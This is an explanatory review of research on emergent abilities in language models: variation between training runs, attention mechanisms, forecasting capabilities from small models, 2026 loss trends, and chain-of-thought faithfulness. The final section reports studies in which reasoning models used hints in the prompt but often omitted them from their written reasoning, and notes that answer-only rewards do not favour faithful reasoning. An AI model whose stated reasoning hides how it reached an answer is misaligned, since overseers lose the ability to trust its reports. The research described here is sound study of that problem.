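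The share of successes rises by 20 points at every step and the average by 16, but the typical run goes from 10% to 90% between sizes 3 and 4. Researchers usually train one large model of each size because of the cost. With these numbers, they would have a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend on luck. In most of the other outcomes, results zigzag, with a larger model failing where a smaller one succeeded.

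Exact-match scoring could also create two groups, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a smooth measure. They took the highest token loss for each sum and averaged it over the test. If no token's loss differs much between two models, this average cannot differ much either, so it does not magnify small differences as exact match does. The runs still split into two groups.

The same thing happened with a real language model, though in a more artificial set-up. Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly all runs of the 500-million-parameter model scored close to zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, all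 of them scored at or above the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already did so in every run at 10%. The runs' losses on MMLU also formed more than one cluster, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (*p* < 0.001).

The successful Qwen models had learned only a modest skill. Guessing among four options scores 25%, and the models near zero were failing to give a valid answer at all. The models differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. This might also explain the threshold that Du and colleagues saw on MMLU. However, scores on a reading test in a similar format improved from the start in their experiments, and they think the difference was due to the difficulty of the questions.

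In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the failed runs had also learned something systematic. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two possible rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first correctly puts "Does" at the front, but the second gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on such sentences and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they always applied the second rule.

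Differences between runs can also make an ability seem to get worse with size, as in the cases Wei used against the mirage argument. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell and then rose again as they widened the networks. The successful runs improved throughout, so the dip in the average came from a temporary drop in the chance of success.

Other evidence suggests that luck matters less in ordinary pretraining. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports largely stable results, with some exceptions, across ten training runs for each of five Pythia sizes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, two of three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model reached about 76% and the third only 68.7%, but three runs are far too few to show that results cluster.

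Zhao's findings also qualify those of Du and colleagues. Across the 80 Qwen runs, the general training loss formed one smooth cluster, while the loss on MMLU did not. Two models can therefore have almost the same overall loss even when only one of them has a particular ability. Du and colleagues trained each of their three large models only once, so they could not have seen this.

### What changes inside the network

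Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal change behind such jumps. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token *i*, a head assigns a weight *w* to that token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and then combines the information *v* it has taken from them:

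$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Early in training, the heads they examined spread their attention weight almost evenly across tokens. A sparse pattern puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens. Two heads with sparse patterns are enough to continue a repeated text such as A B C A B. One attends to the previous token, so the network records at C that B came before it. The other, called an induction head, attends from the second B to the token that followed the earlier B, which is C, and copies it.

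Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. In one task the model saw a string, followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. All ten runs at each of 160 and 410 million parameters succeeded, but some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the time varied a lot between runs. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps.

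Probability is a smooth measure, but it still makes late progress look bigger. A fall in loss from 5 to 4 raises the probability from 0.7% to 1.8%, while a fall from 1 to 0 raises it from 37% to 100%. So we can't tell from the curve alone whether anything changed suddenly. An experiment on the checkpoints just before and after the jump is more informative.

The researchers ran the same text through both checkpoints. They then copied the attention weights of one head from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaving everything else unchanged, including the information *v*. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the change raised the probability of the right token. When they copied the weights of the top 16 heads together, the earlier checkpoint closed most of the gap. The same method worked on three other tasks, such as continuing a numbered list and working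 out which of two people in a sentence received something.

This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the attention weights directly and the answer changed. The earlier model already had most of what it needed to give the right answer, but was attending to the wrong parts of the text. However, the two checkpoints were close together, so the experiment does not show whether the same patterns would have helped a much earlier checkpoint. Choosing the heads by their effect on the same text also makes a large result more likely. The transplant shows that the patterns are enough to produce the answer, but not why the network took so long to learn them.

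Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one, the model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on three of the originals. The loss on a given output bit stayed flat and then fell suddenly, and in one case they traced, two attention heads began attending to the right three inputs at the same moment. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the correct pattern from the start, the flat stretch disappeared. In a second task, networks made no progress on the longest inputs in 10,000 steps, but with this help they began to improve after about 100. Finding the pattern was therefore the slow part of learning, at least in these tasks.

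More heads also helped, even at the same total width. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches separately, so more heads make it more likely that one finds the pattern. That would explain why larger models succeed more often and earlier. A network that learns fixed connections between positions instead of using attention learned the 16-bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the second task. How suddenly a network learns can therefore depend on its design as well as the task.

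*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. Olsson and colleagues changed the design of a transformer to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they never developed otherwise, and deeper models gained it earlier.

Even when an ability improves suddenly under smooth measures, some parts of the network may change gradually. In a controlled study that Barez and colleagues cite, many attention heads gradually began to act like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) likewise finds that networks gradually build internal features that have no visible effect until the network suddenly masters the task.

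### From small models to large ones

The evidence for randomness comes mostly from very small models and simple tasks. Baherwani and colleagues tested no models above a billion parameters, and say it is an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Each of their main tests also used a single piece of text. The moment of learning varied between texts within the same task, so an average over many questions would rise less abruptly.

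Small models are also unusually sensitive to their training settings, such as how far each step shifts the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws in models with 4 to 268 million parameters. They could not see a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, but they could with 256, even in the smallest models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

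This matters for the minimum capacity that Zhao and colleagues reported. They varied the seed hundreds of times but kept the training settings fixed for each task. Some of the failures, and perhaps the three-layer minimum, could be due to those settings rather than the size of the network, so a smaller model might succeed with better settings.

Loss is the measure that can be most safely extrapolated to larger scales, but Lourie and colleagues warn that even with loss, small errors grow. To predict abilities from loss, they rely on a result close to Du's, that models with equal loss have equal abilities, and they stress that this holds only if the models are trained on the same text.

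The timing of some internal changes may be regular too. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula for the number of training updates before induction heads form:

$$U = e^{13.54}\, B^{-0.470}\, C^{-0.589}$$

Here *B* is the number of texts in each update and *C* is their length in tokens. Doubling the length cuts the number of updates by about a third, but in Baherwani's artificial tasks, longer inputs generally made learning slower. The two results may be compatible, since a longer passage of real text contains more repeated phrases to learn from. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a rule from an artificial task holds for natural language.

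Larger models failed less often in both sets of experiments, so bad luck is unlikely to stop a large model from learning something as simple as copying. Harder abilities may still depend on luck in large models, but testing this directly would mean training the same large model many times, which is extremely expensive.

### When a jump counts as emergence

None of these curves would be enough to show emergence for Krakauer and colleagues, who require a simpler organisation inside the network. A few new variables must let someone predict the system's behaviour while ignoring the details underneath, as an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. The change does not have to be sudden.

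A sudden jump in performance isn't sufficient for emergence either. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, and then work perfectly, but it improves suddenly only because someone finished it. Krakauer and colleagues think a language model could be similar, because training adjusts every parameter individually towards a target. They list five possible signs of emergence: a new organisation that comes with scale, a rapid change of phase, compressed internal representations, a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities, and the use of an ability in new tasks. An emergent system should show at least some of these, and the first two count only if they come with a new and simpler description.

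The 16-bit task supports their argument that a jump is not enough. Loss dropped suddenly as the model learned each output bit, but the attention heads only reproduced the list of relevant inputs that the researchers had written into the task, so the result provided no shorter description of anything. By contrast, Barez and colleagues describe networks that learned to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, using trigonometric identities. Those identities compactly describe what the networks do, and the mechanism grew gradually while accuracy on new problems stayed near chance.

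Induction heads come closer to meeting the conditions. Their behaviour can be described as "find the last place this happened and copy what came next", which is much shorter than a list of millions of parameters and applies to words the model has never seen together. Baherwani's transplant adds evidence that the attention patterns cause the behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues found such causal evidence weak in the better-known case of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board.

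But the description does not yet let anyone ignore the details. The researchers needed 16 heads, not two, to recover the ability, and in the 410-million-parameter model the important heads for different texts overlapped only partly, though about five times as much as chance would predict. Baherwani and colleagues did not try the stricter test of writing down the simple rule, using it to predict what the model will do with new texts, including its mistakes, and checking the predictions. Their results show a good candidate for emergence in a very simple skill, but they provide no internal evidence for or against emergence in the abilities that started the argument, such as three-digit addition in GPT-3.

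The definition is hard to apply because researchers who find no compact description of how a large model does something can't tell whether none exists or they haven't found it yet. A developer who worries about a harmful ability appearing without warning also has reason to care about the jump, even if it doesn't meet the conditions for emergence.

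## Forecasting an ability before the model is trained

The second half of the 2022 definition is that nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Researchers can test this by using small models to forecast a large model's performance, then training the large model and comparing its performance with the forecast. The forecast depends heavily on which measurement they extrapolate, because small models that all score close to zero may still differ in the probability they assign to right answers, or in how often they succeed over thousands of attempts.

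### From computation to loss to score

In most forecasts, researchers first predict the large model's pretraining loss from the amount of computation its training will use, and then predict its task score from that loss.

For the first step, Lourie and colleagues use a common form of the scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

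Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model gets less text. The best split is the point where moving computation from one to the other no longer helps, which is where α*A*/*N*^α equals β*B*/*D*^β. If developers keep to that split as the budget grows, both terms shrink at the same rate:

$$L - L_\infty \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If α and β are both 0.34, the exponent is −0.17, and using ten times as much computation cuts the gap between the loss and its floor by about a third.

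Errors in this step grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. They also depend on training details unrelated to size, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each update shifts the parameters. Lourie and colleagues cut the squared error of their extrapolations by 98% by lowering the learning rate over the course of each run.

The second step needs a curve from loss to score. For a test with four options, it might look like this:

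$$\text{score}(L) = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{(L - L_0)/w}}$$

A model with a high loss guesses and scores 25%. At a loss of *L*₀, the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and *w* sets how gradual the rise is. A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. Suppose *w* is 0.05 and the researcher expects the large model to reach exactly *L*₀, for a score of 62.5%. If the loss turns out 0.05 higher, the score is only 45%, and if it is 0.05 lower, the score is 80%.

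The small models have the opposite problem. A model with a loss 0.30 above *L*₀ scores 25.2%, and one with a loss 0.25 above it scores 25.5%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by more than a percentage point, so the researcher cannot tell these models apart by their scores. The scores would fit almost any value of *L*₀ below the models' losses, and the researcher needs that value to forecast when the ability appears.

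A curve that fits one set of models perfectly may still not apply to another, because models with equal loss can differ in ability if they were trained on different text or, sometimes, just with a different random seed.

### How wrong options spoil a forecast

Multiple-choice tests add a difficulty of their own. Consider one question with three options, of which A is right.

| Option | Smaller model | Larger model |
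|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The larger model gives the right answer more probability, so its loss on that answer falls from 1.02 to 0.82. Its Brier score, summed over the options, improves from 0.61 to 0.57. But the smaller model picks A and the larger one picks B, so accuracy on this question falls from 1 to 0. The larger model gives less probability to C, an absurd option, but most of the probability C lost went to B, a tempting wrong answer.

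With three options, a model always picks the right answer if that answer gets more than half of the probability, and never picks it if it gets less than a third. Between a third and a half, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability between the two wrong options.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and other colleagues identified this as a reason for failed forecasts. They studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The log-probability of the right answer was closely related to the computation used in training. That relationship weakened as they converted the log-probability to a probability, compared it with the probabilities of the listed wrong options, and counted only whether it was the highest, which gives accuracy. They concluded that a forecaster must also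 predict how the probabilities of particular wrong options change with scale, and thought this might be possible.

Such reversals partly cancel out over a whole benchmark, unless many questions have the same kind of tempting mistake. In that case the score can fall before it rises, as in the examples Wei used to defend emergence.

Failed forecasts are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports predictable scaling in only 39% of the cases examined, a figure Lourie and colleagues still cite in 2026. It also reports that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. These results are strong evidence against forecasting by fitting a simple curve to benchmark scores. Forecasts that use more information from the small models may still work, and several groups have looked for such information.

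### Getting more information from small models

One method, PassUntil, counts very rare successes. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. A normal test gives a model one attempt at each question. With PassUntil, the tester keeps sampling answers until the model has succeeded a set number of times, then divides that number by the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts then scores about 0.01% instead of zero.

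The earlier formula for exact match shows why this helps. If the loss on a task falls as a power of *N*, the success rate *S* should follow

$$S(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where *c* depends on the task. Suppose α is 0.5 and the smallest model succeeds 0.01% of the time. Each fourfold increase in size then halves −ln *S*, so the next three models succeed 1%, 10% and 32% of the time. On an ordinary test the rise would look sudden, but anyone who had measured the first two rates could have predicted the other two.

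Hu and colleagues used this approach to predict how well a 2.4-billion-parameter model would write code before they trained it, and were off by 0.05%. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that nobody can forecast a task score from smaller models. However, they also found abilities that improved faster than the formula allows, which it would have underestimated. The method also takes many attempts when successes are rare. To see ten successes at a rate of one in 10,000, the tester needs about 100,000 attempts and a way to check them all with little effort. Code suits the method because a program can run the tests, but four-option multiple-choice questions don't, because a model that knows nothing still guesses correctly a quarter of the time.

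In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on examples of a task. This moved the jump to weaker models, and more examples moved it further. They then fitted a curve for how the threshold shifts with the amount of extra training, and extended it back to a model with none. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

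Four times the computation is enough to train a model with twice the parameters on twice the text. With the exponent above, that cuts the gap between the loss and its floor by only about a fifth. Also, the large models in these tests already existed, so Snell and colleagues were checking whether the method would have worked.

Developers often face the easier question of which of several training texts will produce the best model. Magnusson and colleagues built *DataDecide* (2025) to study it, training models of 14 sizes on each of 25 collections of text. They used the small models to predict how the collections would rank when used to train a one-billion-parameter model. When they scored the small models by the probability assigned to right answers instead of by accuracy, they predicted more than 80% of the pairwise comparisons correctly on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the large model's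 computation. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so a developer who was right 80% of the time would still misorder 60 of them, compared with about 150 by guessing at random.

A ranking like this can be right even if every predicted score is wrong, so it is useful for choosing data but cannot show whether the large model will be able to do something new.

In May 2026, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, improved on these results by having models read solutions instead of writing them. They take a worked solution by an expert, who can be a person or a stronger model, and run it through the model they want to assess. At each token they measure something about the model's predictions, such as whether the expert's next token is among its five most probable. They then average the measurements *m* with weights *w*, which can favour,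 for example, rare tokens or points where the model is uncertain:

$$\text{proxy} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Combining ten measurements with eight kinds of weight gave 80 possible proxies. A small model that could never solve a problem may still assign a higher or lower probability to the expert's steps, and that difference appears long before any correct answers do.

On the *DataDecide* collections, the best proxy got more than 85% of the pairs right using models of 4 million parameters and about 0.001% of the large model's computation. Benchmark scores needed about 10,000 times as much computation to do as well. Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 existing reasoning models on six hard benchmarks and measured agreement with the true order by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A combination of proxies reached 0.81, compared with 0.36 for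 loss on ordinary web text.

Their test closest to a real forecast used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published copies from throughout training. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million. The table gives the errors in percentage points for four of the ten benchmarks and the average for all ten.

| Benchmark | Proxy | Loss | Computation |
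|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

An average error of 2.4 points is good enough for many decisions, but one of the older methods did better on five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe the proxy as comparable in those cases, which overstates how well it did on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. They also forecast the later stages of one model's training rather than the result of training a larger one, and they acknowledge that they have not shown the same regularity across model sizes. They did not try to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems this way.

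### What "at scale" means in 2026

When Wei and colleagues plotted scores against computation in 2022, they could use computation as a rough measure of how advanced a model was. It is now a much less reliable measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If that amount keeps falling, a threshold stated as a number of operations will soon be out of date.

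Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which he thinks has contributed more to recent gains than computation has. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even if no single training run is enormous.

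The constants in a scaling law describe one way of building and training a model. A law fitted to the methods of 2024 gives the loss that those methods would reach with more computation, but a developer in 2026 may do much better with newer ones. A forecast that simply extends the past can miss by years, as OpenAI's figures show. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study from the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the company's loss on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed nearly seven years, until about 2030, to get from GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 to 0.76, but it reached 0.76 in 2026.

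It isn't clear why the loss fell faster. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the faster decline may not last.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because it comes after pretraining and the pretraining loss does not reflect it. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o3 scored 149. 机器之心 gives GPT-4.5 a lower loss than o3, 0.876 compared with 0.902. A forecaster who used computation to predict loss, and loss to predict the score, would therefore have expected GPT-4.5 to be the stronger model, but it scored only 137.

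So "at scale" now covers at least three things: the computation used in pretraining, the efficiency of the methods, and the amount of reinforcement learning afterwards. The forecasting methods described above were mostly designed for pretraining computation.

### Averages, benchmarks and abilities nobody has tested

The scores of 127, 137 and 149 come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, builds the index by combining results from many benchmarks on one scale. Averages of this kind are easier to forecast than their parts. If one of 50 benchmarks jumps by 50 points, a simple average moves by only one point, and surprises in opposite directions cancel out.

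Forecast errors do not cancel out across benchmarks when a surprise affects all of them at once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. A forecaster who had extended the trend from 2022 and 2023 would have underestimated later scores on nearly every benchmark.

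The overall trend can also hide differences between developers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, separates the index by company. OpenAI's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's trend was roughly a straight line before and after its change. OpenAI's models held the record for a while after the first change, so anyone who extended the overall trend then was mostly extending OpenAI's. On this account, Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier.

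Forecasting scores on a named benchmark is harder, for the reasons given above, but Hu, Snell, Patel and their colleagues have shown that it is sometimes possible. The 2022 claim is therefore too strong if it means that studying small models can never reveal what a larger one will do. It is more accurate as a claim about extrapolating from benchmark scores, which is what developers had mostly done.

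These methods all require choosing the task in advance. PassUntil needs a way to check answers, Snell's method needs training examples, and the proxies need a worked solution. None of them would help with the case that worried Ganguli and colleagues in 2022, a harmful ability that nobody had thought to test for. A forecast of overall performance does not help much either, because a higher index score or a lower loss could come with many different sets of abilities.

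Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use the loss as a shared measure of progress. When he published OpenAI's figures, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki did make one such forecast, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

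OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, so people will soon be able to check the loss forecast. The ability forecast is too vague to judge right or wrong, and a safety team could not design a test from it.

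## What a written chain of thought contributes to the answer

One important difference between GPT-4o and the much stronger o3 is that OpenAI trained o3 to write a long chain of thought before answering. This text raises three separate questions that people often treat as one: whether it improves the answer, whether it describes how the model computed the answer, and whether each step affects the result. For example, a model might do much better with written steps even if half of them have no effect and the rest misdescribe what the network did.

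### Why extra tokens can help

A transformer handles each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Within that pass, each layer can use results from the layers below it but not from those above. If a calculation has many steps and each needs the result of the one before, the model can run out of layers. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token chosen at the top of the network enters at the bottom on the next pass, where every layer can use it.

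The problem "if *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21, what is 3*y* − 79?" takes two steps, first finding that *y* is 81 and then that the answer is 164. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave problems like this to DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. At each layer, they translated the activations, the numbers inside the network, into the tokens those numbers most resembled. When the model had to answer at once, it worked through the whole chain in a single pass, with the early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones, and got 31% of the problems right. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. Once 81 was in the text, the model only had to work out 3 × 81 − 79.

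A written step also loses information. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 17 bits, while the activations at each layer consist of about 7,000 numbers.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains the established result that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that split into parts it can work on simultaneously. On standard assumptions, this excludes some simple-sounding tasks, such as deciding whether a large road network connects two towns. A long enough chain of thought removes the restriction. A row of meaningless dots gives the model more places to compute in parallel but leaves the restriction in place, because a dot carries no result back to the network's first layer.

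If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers, some intermediate results must pass through the text, though not necessarily in a form people can read. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that researchers should treat the tokens as a store that carries a computation from one pass to the next, whatever the words mean in English.

### From a prompt to a trained habit

Chain-of-thought prompts in 2022 did not always need solved examples, since adding "Let's think step by step" could be enough. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the first reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, in 2024, and it needed no such prompt.

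Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Semantics* that when developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. A chain of thought that contains a mistake but ends correctly gets the same reward as a sound one. Training therefore favours text that improves answers, whether or not it also describes the model's computation. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted this training would make chains of thought faithful.

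Researchers have tested the faithfulness of chains of thought by putting a hint about the answer in the prompt. Brauer and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models used such hints but often mentioned them in less than 20% of cases, though much more in some settings. When a model leaves out a hint it used, its chain of thought describes a different route to the answer from the one it took.

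OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outside researchers work mostly with open models or with small ones they train themselves.

### Dots in place of steps

If a written chain of thought helps only because it gives the model extra passes, meaningless tokens should help too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by replacing the chain of thought with a row of full stops, and found no gain.

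Pfau and colleagues showed that a transformer can nevertheless learn to use filler dots. They trained a network with four layers and 34 million parameters to decide whether a list of short digit strings contains three that add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. With 12 strings of three digits, the network reached 100% accuracy when it had dots before the answer. Without dots it reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. On an easier task about pairs, it scored 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with dots and 78.7% with neither.

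Dots helped only when the networks had the right training. Half the training examples wrote out the sum of every pair, and no sum depended on another, so each dot could replace one sum. Networks trained on dots alone did no better than networks without dots. When the steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, as steps in human working usually do, eight of nine networks failed to benefit from dots.

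Large models have since begun to benefit without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model could not write out its working. In the experiments by Brauer and colleagues, dots raised DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% on the equation problems, and Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, from 18% to 36%. Other gains were small. DeepSeek V3 rose only from 21% to 24% on sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and a large Qwen model did not improve on addition.

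To check whether the model was using the dots, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but different values of *y*, and copied the activations at the dots from one problem into the other. The answer changed in 35% of cases. In 6% it became the answer to the other problem, and that answer usually moved much higher in the model's ranking of possible tokens. The activations at the dots therefore affected the result, although most of the changed answers did not match the other problem's answer.

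Dots did not work the same way as written steps, however. The intermediate values appeared at the same depths as in an immediate answer, but were spread over more positions. The equations are probably short enough to fit within the model's 60 or so layers, so extra positions help. A problem with hundreds of dependent steps would not fit, so dots could not replace the written steps.

### Training on the wrong working

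Valmeekam and colleagues, who worked in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested whether the written steps have to be correct. They chose mazes because a program can check every step. A\*, a standard search algorithm, explores a maze by always expanding the square *n* with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g* is the distance already travelled from the start and *h* is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The researchers recorded each square the algorithm considered and used this record, or trace, as the chain of thought. They then trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes.

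A model trained only on mazes and their solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Adding correct search traces to the training data raised this to 79.9%. A model trained on shuffled traces, where each maze was paired with the record of a search through an unrelated one, solved 83.3%, although none of the traces it produced was valid for the maze it was solving. On more open, cave-like mazes, the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and the model trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1%. Fine-tuning an existing Qwen model with 8 billion parameters gave broadly similar results.

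This is strong evidence that written steps can improve answers without describing a method for the problem. Training on shuffled traces does not reward a model for relying on their content, so the model presumably solves the maze in its hidden activations, as the large models do with dots. But the researchers changed the training text, so the experiment does not show how a model trained on correct steps would perform if someone replaced those steps halfway through an answer.

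Another of the group's results suggests that such a model does use its steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, but it recovered as they shuffled more. They conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. We would also expect the initial drop in accuracy if a model trained mostly on correct traces depends on them.

The model trained on correct traces usually wrote valid ones. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of its right answers followed a trace with no errors, even though a trace can run to thousands of tokens. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on the cave-like mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the other type of maze, both figures rose.

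The length of a trace was also an unreliable sign of the problem's difficulty. On familiar mazes, the model wrote longer traces when A\* needed a longer search, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but on unfamiliar mazes the correlation was only 0.02.

### Which steps change the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, measured the effect of individual steps in existing models. They changed the numbers in a step by up to 3, stopped the model there, and had it complete the words "The final result is". They recorded the probability *P* of the answer the model had originally given. Then they did the same after altering all the earlier steps as well, in case the step mattered only when the model had nothing else to go on. The score for a step is

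$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{altered}}\big|_{\text{earlier steps intact}} + \big|P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{altered}}\big|_{\text{earlier steps altered}}\Big)$$

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.98 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.2. The researchers called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less.

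The tests covered eleven open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks of earlier work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely reduced Nemotron's accuracy, while removing high-scoring ones quickly ruined it.

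The group also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. Its accuracy on the same kind of problem stayed at 88%, and its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488. This is a cut of a third. The paper reports the cut as 66%, but that is the share of tokens that remained.

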